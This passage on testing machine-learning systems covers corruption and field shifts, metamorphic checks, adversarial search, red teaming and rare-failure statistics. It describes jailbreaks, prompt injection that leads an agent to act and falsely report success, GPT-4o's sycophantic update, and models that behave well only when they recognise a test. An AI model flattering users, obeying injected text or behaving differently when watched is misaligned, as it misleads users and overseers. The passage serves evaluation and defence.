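Scores have improved a great deal since then. The last five rows of the table come from *DINOv3* (2025), which tested large pretrained image models with a simple classifier trained on top.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Mean corruption error |
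|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |

SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on ordinary photographs, but its corruption error is about 50% higher. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for models that take both images and text, whose accuracy was only weakly correlated with their robustness to 14 kinds of corruption.

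A good score on ImageNet-C does not show that a model can handle every kind of corruption, and the average can hide large differences between kinds. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested small networks on a harder set of corruptions at the highest severity. One of these, DeiT-S, correctly classified 66% of photographs with "brownish noise" but only 19% with "inverse sparkles". The highest severity can also make the test unfair. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out of its ImageNet-C tests because the corruption often hides the object, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model.

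### Shifts collected in the field

Artificial corruptions are easy to control, but robustness to them may not carry over to shifts that happen in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Some test a model on sources it has never seen, such as new hospitals. Others measure its performance on each group in the training data and report the lowest result. The table gives results for standard training on five of the datasets.

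| Dataset and task | What the score measures | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours in tissue | Accuracy at a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam, animal species | Macro-F1 on new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Accuracy in the worst region, later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst demographic group | 92.2% (average) | 56.0% |
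| Amazon, star ratings | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% (average) | 53.8% |

Macro-F1 averages the scores for each species, which are based on missed animals and false identifications, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The Amazon measure is a compromise between the model's performance on the average reviewer and on the worst one, whose score might depend on a few odd reviews.

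A drop in score can also mean that the new cases are harder. In one of the ten datasets, models have to find wheat heads in photographs of fields. If the plants grow closer together in the test region, a model trained there would struggle too. Where possible, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test region, and compared both models on the same test images. They did this for FMoW, so the difference of 16.3 points is not due only to harder images.

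WILDS can't show how often real shifts hurt performance, because the researchers chose datasets with large performance drops. They left out several with small drops, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places and one on reviews from different Yelp users.

Training methods designed for such shifts mostly failed to beat standard training in the original study. The exception was on CivilComments, where one method raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. More recent work starts from pretrained models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, scored poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without further training but improved substantially with it. *Proposal2Adapter* (November 2026) scored 39.2 on iWildCam with a version of CLIP that adjusts to each new camera from a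 few examples. On FMoW, its accuracy was 59.0% overall and 46.5% in the worst region.

Accuracy can still drop at new locations. *WildIng* (2026) reports that wildlife models based on CLIP often perform poorly in places they were not trained on. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained with the original Camelyon17 recipe was 96.6% accurate at its training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. These models are all fairly small, and much larger ones may do better.

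*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) evaluated over 500 models on five properties: ordinary accuracy, robustness to shift, resistance to deliberate manipulation, calibration, and the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. These properties were largely independent of each other, so no single test can replace the others. The paper also averaged them into one score, but in that average, excellent accuracy can offset a complete inability to flag unfamiliar inputs.

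### Checking answers against each other

All these tests need correct answers, which are expensive to collect. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking how a model's answers to related inputs compare. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

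Consistency checks test whether a model's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. For example, a model should give the same answer when its input is paraphrased. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", then "entailment" after researchers paraphrased the input. At least one answer must be wrong, and a program can detect this without determining which one.

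In 2020, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built such checks into CheckList, a method for testing language software without a full specification. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a model should not rate as negative.
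- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

Templates can turn one test idea into hundreds of cases. When these tests were run on commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative, Google's failed 54% of those with simple negated criticism, 21% of those that changed a location, and 35% of those that added a negative phrase. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, had been 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but they failed 74% and 30% of the time on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

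These models are old, but the method helped people find faults they would otherwise have missed. In a two-hour experiment with 18 participants, those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing, those given its list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given its templates found 6.2. In a session of about five hours, a Microsoft team used CheckList to find many new faults in a commercial model it had already tested extensively.

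A similar approach still finds failures in current models. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any failure had all their failures on a single question. Changing a question's details may therefore expose an error that a model repeats every time it is asked the original question.

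The main drawback of these tests is false alarms, which can occur when an automatic rewording changes the meaning of the input and therefore the correct answer. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of tests, and some of these violations revealed faults that tests with labeled answers had missed. But when the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

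Metamorphic tests also miss errors that don't violate the relation being tested. For example, a program that rates every message as positive passes all the invariance tests. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, that a model that passes a few simple tests may still be unfair in ways those tests don't cover.

### How small slices mislead

Dividing a test into slices makes each result less certain. If a model is right on 90% of n independent cases, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

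√(0.9 × 0.1 / n).

If a model scores 90% accuracy on a slice of 200 cases, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 cases per slice, or 45,000 for 50 slices.

Checking many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on all 50 slices, and an evaluator tests each slice for lower accuracy at the 5% significance level. On average, 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 slices will fail by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If each slice has 200 cases, the lowest of the 50 scores will typically be around 85%, so worst-group accuracy makes the model look weaker on some slices even though it is equally accurate on all of them.

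The evaluator can use a stricter level of 0.05/50 = 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But a slice would then have to score roughly 7 points below 90% to fail, and the test would miss most slices with a true accuracy of 85%. A better approach is often to use the first round to pick suspicious slices and then test those on new cases. At the 5% level, only about one in twenty of the falsely flagged slices would fail again.

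Results for frontier models have the same weakness. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 88.9% of the question groups about reasoning and language, but there were only 18 such groups, so the 95% interval runs from 72% to 100%. It scored higher on mathematics and rule-following, at 98.3%, but the intervals overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on those questions than on visual ones, and that gap is too large to be sampling noise.

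Evaluators with limited data must choose which slices to measure, and human intuition can be a poor guide to where models fail. When Kelly and colleagues gave people the candidate questions, people did best on vision, where models do worst. Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

Accuracy also varies when a model is retrained. Koh and colleagues found that models trained on Camelyon17 averaged 70.3% accuracy at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. Testing more tissue from that hospital would not reduce this variation.

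### An update that passed its tests

More precise measurement would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

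Before the release, OpenAI evaluated the update on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive test results, and it released the update.

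The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The user ratings may well have accurately measured what people liked. The mistake was to treat approval as a measure of benefit, when an answer that pleases someone can also encourage a harmful decision. Breaking the ratings down by slice might not have revealed this, because the people most at risk could have liked the flattery too. A simple invariance test might have helped, in which a tester describes the same business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then checks whether the model's assessment changes.

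OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about the rollback, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a change that harms one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people, but it would barely move an average rating in a small trial.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain updates before release. It also committed to blocking a release if testers judge that it has problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good.

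## Searching for failures with adversarial tests

A fixed set of tests, such as OpenAI's for the GPT-4o update, can reveal only failures that its makers thought of or happened to collect. Adversarial testing searches for inputs or situations that make a system fail, instead of sampling typical ones. A program usually runs the search. It tries an input, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next input.

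### From typical inputs to the worst one

Ordinary test accuracy estimates the average loss over typical inputs, E[L(y, f(x))]. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a different quantity:

R_adv = E[ max over δ in S of L(y, f(x + δ)) ].

Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the evaluator allows. For each test case, the formula takes the largest loss any allowed change can cause, then averages these losses over the cases. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, 1 − R_adv is the robust accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right under every allowed change.

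The evaluator has to choose S so that no change in it alters the right answer. For images, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most ε. A common ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, and people barely notice changes that small. An altered input that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example.

A simple model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results. A total above 0 gives one answer and a total below 0 gives the other. Suppose the total for one test case is 0.5. If every input with a positive weight is lowered by 0.06 and every input with a negative weight is raised by 0.06, each change lowers the total by 0.0006. Together they lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, which flips the answer.

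If the 1,000 changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel out. The typical shift is √1000 × 0.0006, or about 0.02. A shift of 0.5 would be 26 times as large, and its probability is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, so random testing would never find this failure. For the same reason, a model can do well on a suite of random corruptions such as ImageNet-C and still have adversarial examples.

### Projected gradient descent

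In the simple model, the weights give the worst direction. In a neural network the worst direction differs from one input to the next, but the gradient gives a good approximation to it. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per input, for how much the loss would change if that input rose slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise it:

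x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + α sign(∇ₓ L(y, f(x_t))) ].

For an image, the search runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the allowed range around it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each pixel. The loss is usually −log p, where p is the confidence in the right answer, because a score of 0 or 1 does not respond to tiny changes.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
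4. Bring back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range of brightness. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times. If the model is still right, start again from another random point.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, and the projection would bring it back to 108.

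This search may not find the worst change, because it can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based search would do much better.

They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which developers replace each training image with the altered version that PGD finds, so the network learns to classify the hardest version of each image. Under their strongest attack, their best networks correctly classified 46% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 89% of handwritten digits.

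### Why weak attacks flatter a model

Evaluators measure robust accuracy as the share of cases on which their search finds no failure. The true value can be lower but not higher, so a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common reasons for a poor search. First, ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the result depends heavily on the size chosen. Second, it uses the loss −log p, where p is the network's confidence in the right answer. When p is almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same but can make this kind of attack fail.

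Their remedy for the second problem was a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the right class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. It is positive only when the answer is wrong. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

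Croce and Hein combined four searches into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other using the new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. A case counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks, one each from Mądry and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (2020), and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

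| Test | Mądry | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Attack in the original paper | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
| PGD, usual loss | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| PGD, new loss | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack (any of the four) | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

An evaluator who ran only PGD with the usual loss would have ranked Pang's network far above the other two, although AutoAttack made it fail on every test image. FAB found no failures in Xiao's network. Each layer of that network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump, and the gradient is a poor guide to where the failures are. Random search still found many of them.

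For all but one of 49 networks from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

### Attacks designed for one defence

A defence is any change to a model or its software that is meant to make such attacks fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by which changes to the input are allowed.

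By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test of this kind, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got around all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, each of which had been published at a leading conference. In most cases, accuracy under attack dropped to that of an undefended network. The researchers needed no new techniques. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to their own.

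Tramèr and colleagues describe what a good adaptive evaluation involves. The evaluator attacks the whole system, including any step that cleans up the input first. If that step has no usable gradient, the evaluator can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence involves randomness, the evaluator averages the gradient over many runs. A higher loss has to mean a stronger attack, and it's worth trying several search methods. They also recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because the cause of a failure is then easier to find.

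They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein's automatic test is compatible with this, because they propose it only as a minimum. But recent results with AI agents cast doubt on the conclusion. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help designed algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

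### How robust current models are

Image networks have improved slowly at resisting adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack to compare them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is right on 75.3% of test images when an attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 44% for Mądry's network. The top network is wrong on 6.4% of the unaltered images, so attacks cause mistakes on roughly another 18%.

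Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The same network scores 93.6% on them, and the best network without such training scores 99.5%. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the robust networks' accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. On ImageNet, 30 robust networks averaged 73% on ordinary photographs and 47% under attack, even though the attacks could change each pixel only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

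The allowed changes are much harder to define for language models. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewrite may leave it the same. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, because a general-purpose model has no single task to protect.

Searching for a language model's failures is called red teaming. People can do it by hand, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an automated form. A second model writes a message, reads the tested model's reply, and revises the message. This needs no access to the tested model's internals and produces ordinary conversation. A fixed set of prompts is weaker because it doesn't adapt to the replies. The same loop could search for everyday mistakes, such as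 an airline's AI agent issuing the wrong refund in response to a polite, plausible request.

Most published results concern security instead. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It can cause a silent failure because the agent may follow the instruction and then report to its user that the task went well.

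*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against both kinds of attack. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human red teamers succeeded in every scenario the researchers gave them, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

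Some later results are better. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and tests it with a method adapted from Nasr and colleagues. Attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases with a Gemini model and 9.8% with a Llama model, and a longer search did not raise these rates. Many earlier defences also did well in their developers' own tests, so an independent attempt to break this one would provide stronger evidence.

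The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Reporting a cost is more informative than reporting only a pass, because readers can see how hard the testers tried to find a failure.

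### Searching a simulator

Many failures develop over time rather than from a single altered input. Two aircraft may approach each other safely until one turns and the other, a few seconds later, starts to climb. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for such sequences in a simulator to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or stay level.

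In each simulated second, the search program chooses what the pilots do, such as how fast they turn or climb. A statistical model based on radar records supplies the probability of each choice. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error to increase a reward. For a complete encounter, the reward is

log P(pilots' actions) + R_E if the aircraft nearly collide,

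log P(pilots' actions) − d if they do not,

where R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. A near collision means that they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The distance d guides the search while it has found no failure, and the probability steers it toward failures that are more likely to happen. Without the probability, the program could nearly always cause a crash by having one pilot swerve into the other at the last moment.

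The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation with the same amount of computing time found none. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other and climbed toward it.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same climb rate to follow, so they came closer without gaining any vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three receives conflicting messages from the other two. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

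Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find cases where ACAS X fails and TCAS, the older system, does not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 such cases. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 cases where only TCAS fails. ACAS X was safer overall but had some weaknesses that TCAS lacked, partly because it waits longer before giving a warning. A developer could use the same method before a software update to look for cases that only the old version handles correctly.

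The search treats the simulator as a black box. The simulator only has to return the likelihood of the chosen events and whether a failure has occurred, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. The method therefore also works on learned systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to self-driving cars. In that study, a neural network that chose the events found failures with higher likelihood than the original search method did, and found them more efficiently.

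### Learning from weaker agents

A distance such as d greatly helps a search, but some tests report only success or failure. If a system fails once in 100,000 runs, nearly every result is a success, and those results don't show where to search next.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used the failures of earlier versions of an agent to find failures in the finished one. They studied one agent that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated human body standing. Both had failed often early in training, and the researchers trained a neural network on records from that period to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, and from how far training had progressed. To test each finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted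 risk, and repeated this until it failed.

The table gives the median results over five agents of each kind.

| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for standing. The standing agent had trained on about 300,000 runs. Random testing would need more runs than that for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so an evaluator who ran fewer could easily conclude that the agent never falls.

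Random testing is also a poor way to choose between good agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 of them had not failed once, so the runs gave no way to rank those 36. Using the guided method, the researchers picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they would have picked with random testing.

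The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in related ways. The predicted failure probabilities can be wrong for the finished agent as long as they rank the starting conditions correctly. But if late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it and may direct the search elsewhere. A simpler method, rerunning the cases that caused failures in training, had a similar weakness. One agent trained to stand had learned to handle all of those cases but still failed on others.

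### Turning one hurricane into another

When a computer can calculate gradients through the simulator, a search can use them directly, as PGD does. Hakim and Agrawal did this with NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned part. They wanted to know whether small changes to the starting weather could have turned an ordinary hurricane into one like Sandy, which veered west in 2012 and hit the US East Coast.

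They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022. Their loss had three parts. The main part measured how far the two-day forecast was from very low pressure at a point near Sandy's landfall. The second penalised large changes to the starting conditions, and the third penalised unrealistic noise in the first hour. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program ran the forecast, calculated how each starting value affected the loss, and adjusted the values slightly.

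The unaltered forecast placed Fiona near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa). In the altered forecast, the storm turned west to the target area and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940. For comparison, Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar average size to the starting temperatures. None came close to the altered storm in position or strength. The method also worked on four other hurricanes, which reached between 922 and 936 hPa.

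Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, in a band of low pressure that merged with it. Changing only the surroundings still gave a pressure of 954 hPa. But the model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, so the core may matter more than it does in the model.

Because NeuralGCM is partly learned, the altered starting conditions might be an adversarial example that exploits an error in the model and would not produce such a storm in the real atmosphere. Hakim and Agrawal ran the same starting conditions through two higher-resolution versions of the model, whose learned parts were trained separately, and got similar storms of 927 and 929 hPa. This makes an error specific to one network a less likely explanation, though the three versions share much of their design. Hakim and Agrawal recommend a test in a conventional high-resolution model.

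### Would these failures ever happen?

A search may find failures that would never occur in practice. No camera adds the exact pattern of noise that PGD calculates, and Uesato and colleagues note that many papers have questioned the practical value of robustness to such noise. Lee and colleagues found cases that were hardly realistic, such as pilots who first manoeuvre against the instruction they have just received. Their simulator made sudden manoeuvres too likely because it left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

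The objection is weak when someone has a reason to attack the system, because an attacker will create the unusual input on purpose. In other cases, the evaluator can restrict the search. Uesato and colleagues drew every starting condition from the distribution the agent was supposed to handle, so each failure they found could also have turned up in an ordinary test. Even an unrealistic failure can be informative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that changes that leave people unaffected can reduce a highly accurate model to guessing, which suggests that the model makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

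Finding a failure through search also does not show how common such failures are. Hakim and Agrawal say they do not know the probability of their storms. The low-pressure band in the altered Fiona was about as cold as any on record for the time of year, so the storm is probably very rare. Lee and colleagues could compare the likelihoods of two encounters but could not calculate a collision rate from them. An engineer can often fix a fault without knowing its frequency, but deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell requires a separate estimate of that frequency. Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor to make this estimate.

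### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed one or whether none was possible from that starting position. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which is a reason not to assume that none was possible. An evaluator can learn more from an empty result by running the same search on a system with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, an empty result on the new system is only weak evidence that the system has no faults.

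Only a proof can establish that no failure exists. In the model with 1,000 weights, changing every input by at most ε can shift the total by at most 1,000 × 0.01 × ε = 10ε. The total is 0.5, so no change with ε below 0.05 can flip the answer. Such a guarantee is called certified robustness. For a neural network, a program can work layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every value each unit could take under any allowed change. These ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the program may fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example.

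Proof and search work well together because a proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and a search for failures gives an upper bound. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proof that robust accuracy is at least 93.32% when pixel brightness can change by up to 30% of its range. AutoAttack found no failure on 93.96% of the images, so the true value lies between these two figures, which are less than a percentage point apart.

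Such results have been much harder to get for larger problems. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that networks with a proof were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large changes were allowed. Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty with proofs about aircraft systems, where engineers often have to simplify the system or check only part of it.

A certificate also covers only the changes in S, so a proof about small changes in brightness does not apply if the camera tilts or fog appears. The proof concerns particular test images, so it does not show that the network will be right about new ones. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have broken certified defences too.

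### Models that recognise a test

Both search and ordinary testing rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use. A language model may not, because its input can contain signs of a test, such as an invented company or an unusually neat dilemma. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the cases that look real to it and never in those that look like tests. If it recognises 90% of the test cases as tests, the evaluator will measure a violation rate of 0.1%.

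This can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train a model on situations that resemble their tests, it may learn to behave well only in such situations, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did with blackmail. A test can also exaggerate how badly a model behaves in real work if the model takes the scenario for fiction and plays the villain.

An adaptive search has some protection against this problem. If a model misbehaves only when a case looks real, realistic messages will trigger misbehavior more often, and a search that learns from the replies will move toward them. This works only if the test setup allows realistic cases, so it helps to build tests from records of actual use, with private details removed.

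An evaluator can also run each case in two versions that differ only in a suspected cue, such as the AI's name in Anthropic's dilemmas, and compare the results. A difference shows that the cue matters. If there is no difference, the model may still be responding to a cue that the evaluator has not noticed.

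## How much testing is needed to rule out rare failures

A developer who has fixed every failure they found still needs to know how often the system will fail in use. Ordinary testing answers this quickly if failures are common. But if one trip in a million ends in a failure, most tests will end without one, and the developer has to work out how much that proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, an evaluator can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run very unlikely. At the 95% confidence level, "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%, so the highest rate that remains possible satisfies

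(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is 0.1%. A system that really failed on 0.1% of trials would fail three times in 3,000 on average, and would have about a 5% chance of not failing. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which differs noticeably from 3/n only in small tests. After 10 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

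The 3/n bound is the worst failure rate compatible with the test, so a system that never fails gets the same bound as one that can fail but happened not to during the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies treat this bound as an estimate. When a side effect did not occur in a drug's trials and was reported only after the drug went on sale, they use 3/n to classify how common it is. This can make the side effect look more common than it is.

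### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 250 million miles.

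These figures assume that nobody dies. With one death, the 275 million miles become about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the evaluator has to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is also slow if the difference is modest. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the distance is roughly

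n = λ [1.645 / (H − λ)]²,

which comes to about 5 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven just over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and 271 million by the end of June. At that pace, a fleet covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. But the formula requires independent trials of the same system under the same conditions, which a real fleet rarely provides.

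### When clean trials prove less than they seem to

Trials are not independent if their failures share a cause. Suppose a test consists of 100 trips a day for 30 days, and the only possible failure comes from a faulty map update that affects every trip that day. The test then contains 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. More generally, if each day has m trips and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trips on the same day, the effective number of trials is

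n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 3,000 trips to about 500.

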